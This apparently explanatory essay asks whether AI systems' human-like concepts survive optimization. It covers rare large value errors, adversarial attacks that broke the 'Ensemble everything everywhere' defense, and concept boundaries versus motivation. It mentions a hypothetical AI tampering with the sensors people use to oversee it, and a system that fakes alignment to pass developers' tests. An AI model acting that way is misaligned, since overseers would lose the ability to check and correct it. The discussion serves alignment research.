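Another objection to the critics is that a system with human-like values might never search for whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. People want good friends, but they don't look for whatever would most excite the part of the brain that recognises potential friends. The critics' worry applies most clearly to systems that pick the highest-scoring option from a huge number of possibilities, and it is unclear how closely future AI systems will fit that description.

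### Small errors everywhere or large errors somewhere

Grace also argues that small differences between an AI system's values and a person's may not be catastrophic, since people differ from one another too. Her critics accept this for one kind of small difference. Let U(s) be how good an outcome s really is and U′(s) the system's estimate. If

|U(s) − U′(s)| ≤ ε for every outcome s

then the outcome with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the best outcome, and each of the two estimates is off by at most ε.

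An estimate that is accurate almost everywhere is still dangerous if it is badly wrong in a few places. Suppose one outcome in a million is terrible but gets the system's highest rating. A random sample of a thousand outcomes has only about a 0.1% chance of including one, but a search through all the outcomes would choose one. The critics' example is a system that tampers with the cameras and sensors people use to check on it. If people rate outcomes by what the sensors show, their ratings will be accurate in ordinary situations but completely wrong after the tampering.

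Odd-one-out accuracy can't distinguish the two kinds of error. It is an average over triplets of ordinary photographs, so a network could score at the noise ceiling and still be badly wrong about one picture in a million.

### Classifiers under optimization

Image classifiers make errors of this kind, such as calling an apple a toaster after a change that people barely notice. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) take this to mean that networks and people agree in most cases but not all, and that a motivated attacker can find the exceptions.

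They tried to reduce the disagreement without training on such attacks. Their network receives four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, each with random noise and small shifts. This was inspired by how people see an object through many slightly different glimpses. They also combine predictions from several layers, because an attack that changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" usually leaves the middle layers' predictions at "dog".

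They reported that three such networks, used together, were 72% accurate under attack on a ten-category dataset and 48% accurate on a 100-category one. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Changes to an image that raised its score for a category also tended to make sense to people, which suggested that the networks' concepts stayed close to human ones under optimization.

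The networks were much less robust than these figures suggest. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single networks with the published code and reproduced accuracies of 62% and 48% under the standard attacks. Stronger attacks then reduced these to 11% and 14%. The network's randomness and its way of combining layers had made successful attacks harder to find but had not eliminated most of them. Some of the changes that fooled the networks made sense to people, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not.

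Multi-resolution training is therefore a partial remedy at best, though it does better than an ordinary ensemble of ten networks, whose accuracy falls to about 0% under attacks of the same size. Interpretable changes looked like good evidence of human-like concepts until a more thorough search found exceptions, which suggests that it's hard to judge from a few examples whether a concept holds up under optimization.

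There is little evidence yet on whether generative training helps here. Imagen and Stable Diffusion rely on shape much as people do, but the tests that showed this used a fixed set of altered pictures and didn't search for ones the models get wrong. Researchers could change a photograph of a candelabra as little as possible until a model's representation of it is closer to cats than to other candelabras, then ask people what the picture shows. If the pictures altered for a diffusion model looked more like cats than those altered for SimCLR, that would be evidence for generative training that odd-one-out scores can't provide.

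### Having a concept, getting its boundaries right and acting on it

People can teach an AI system a value by pointing to a concept only if the system has the concept, applies it correctly in unusual cases and is motivated by it. Similarity data are useful mainly for checking whether a network has the concept.

The data show much less about the boundaries of concepts. The THINGS triplets use one ordinary photograph per object, so they can show that a network groups trees with other plants, but not whether it counts a petrified tree or a plastic Christmas tree as a tree. The Levels dataset tests finer distinctions, but it also uses ordinary photographs. One critic of Wentworth's argument predicted that two networks trained on different data would often disagree about cases like the petrified tree. For values, the unusual cases may matter most, because a capable AI system could create situations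 unlike any in its training data.

Similarity data contain no information about motivation. A network that groups a crying child with an injured one has no preference about what happens to either child. Many alignment researchers have long argued that an advanced AI system will understand what people value but not be motivated by it. If they are right, more human-like concepts would solve only the easier part of the problem.

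This may understate how much concepts matter. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data could fully specify. If networks learn such boundaries more easily than he expected, developers have a better target to train towards. Wentworth also argues that if a concept is natural, a system trained to pursue it is less likely to pursue a rough approximation instead.

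But that argument doesn't cover a system that represents human values accurately and uses this knowledge only to pass its developers' tests. Such a system could match human similarity judgments perfectly, so a high score wouldn't rule it out.
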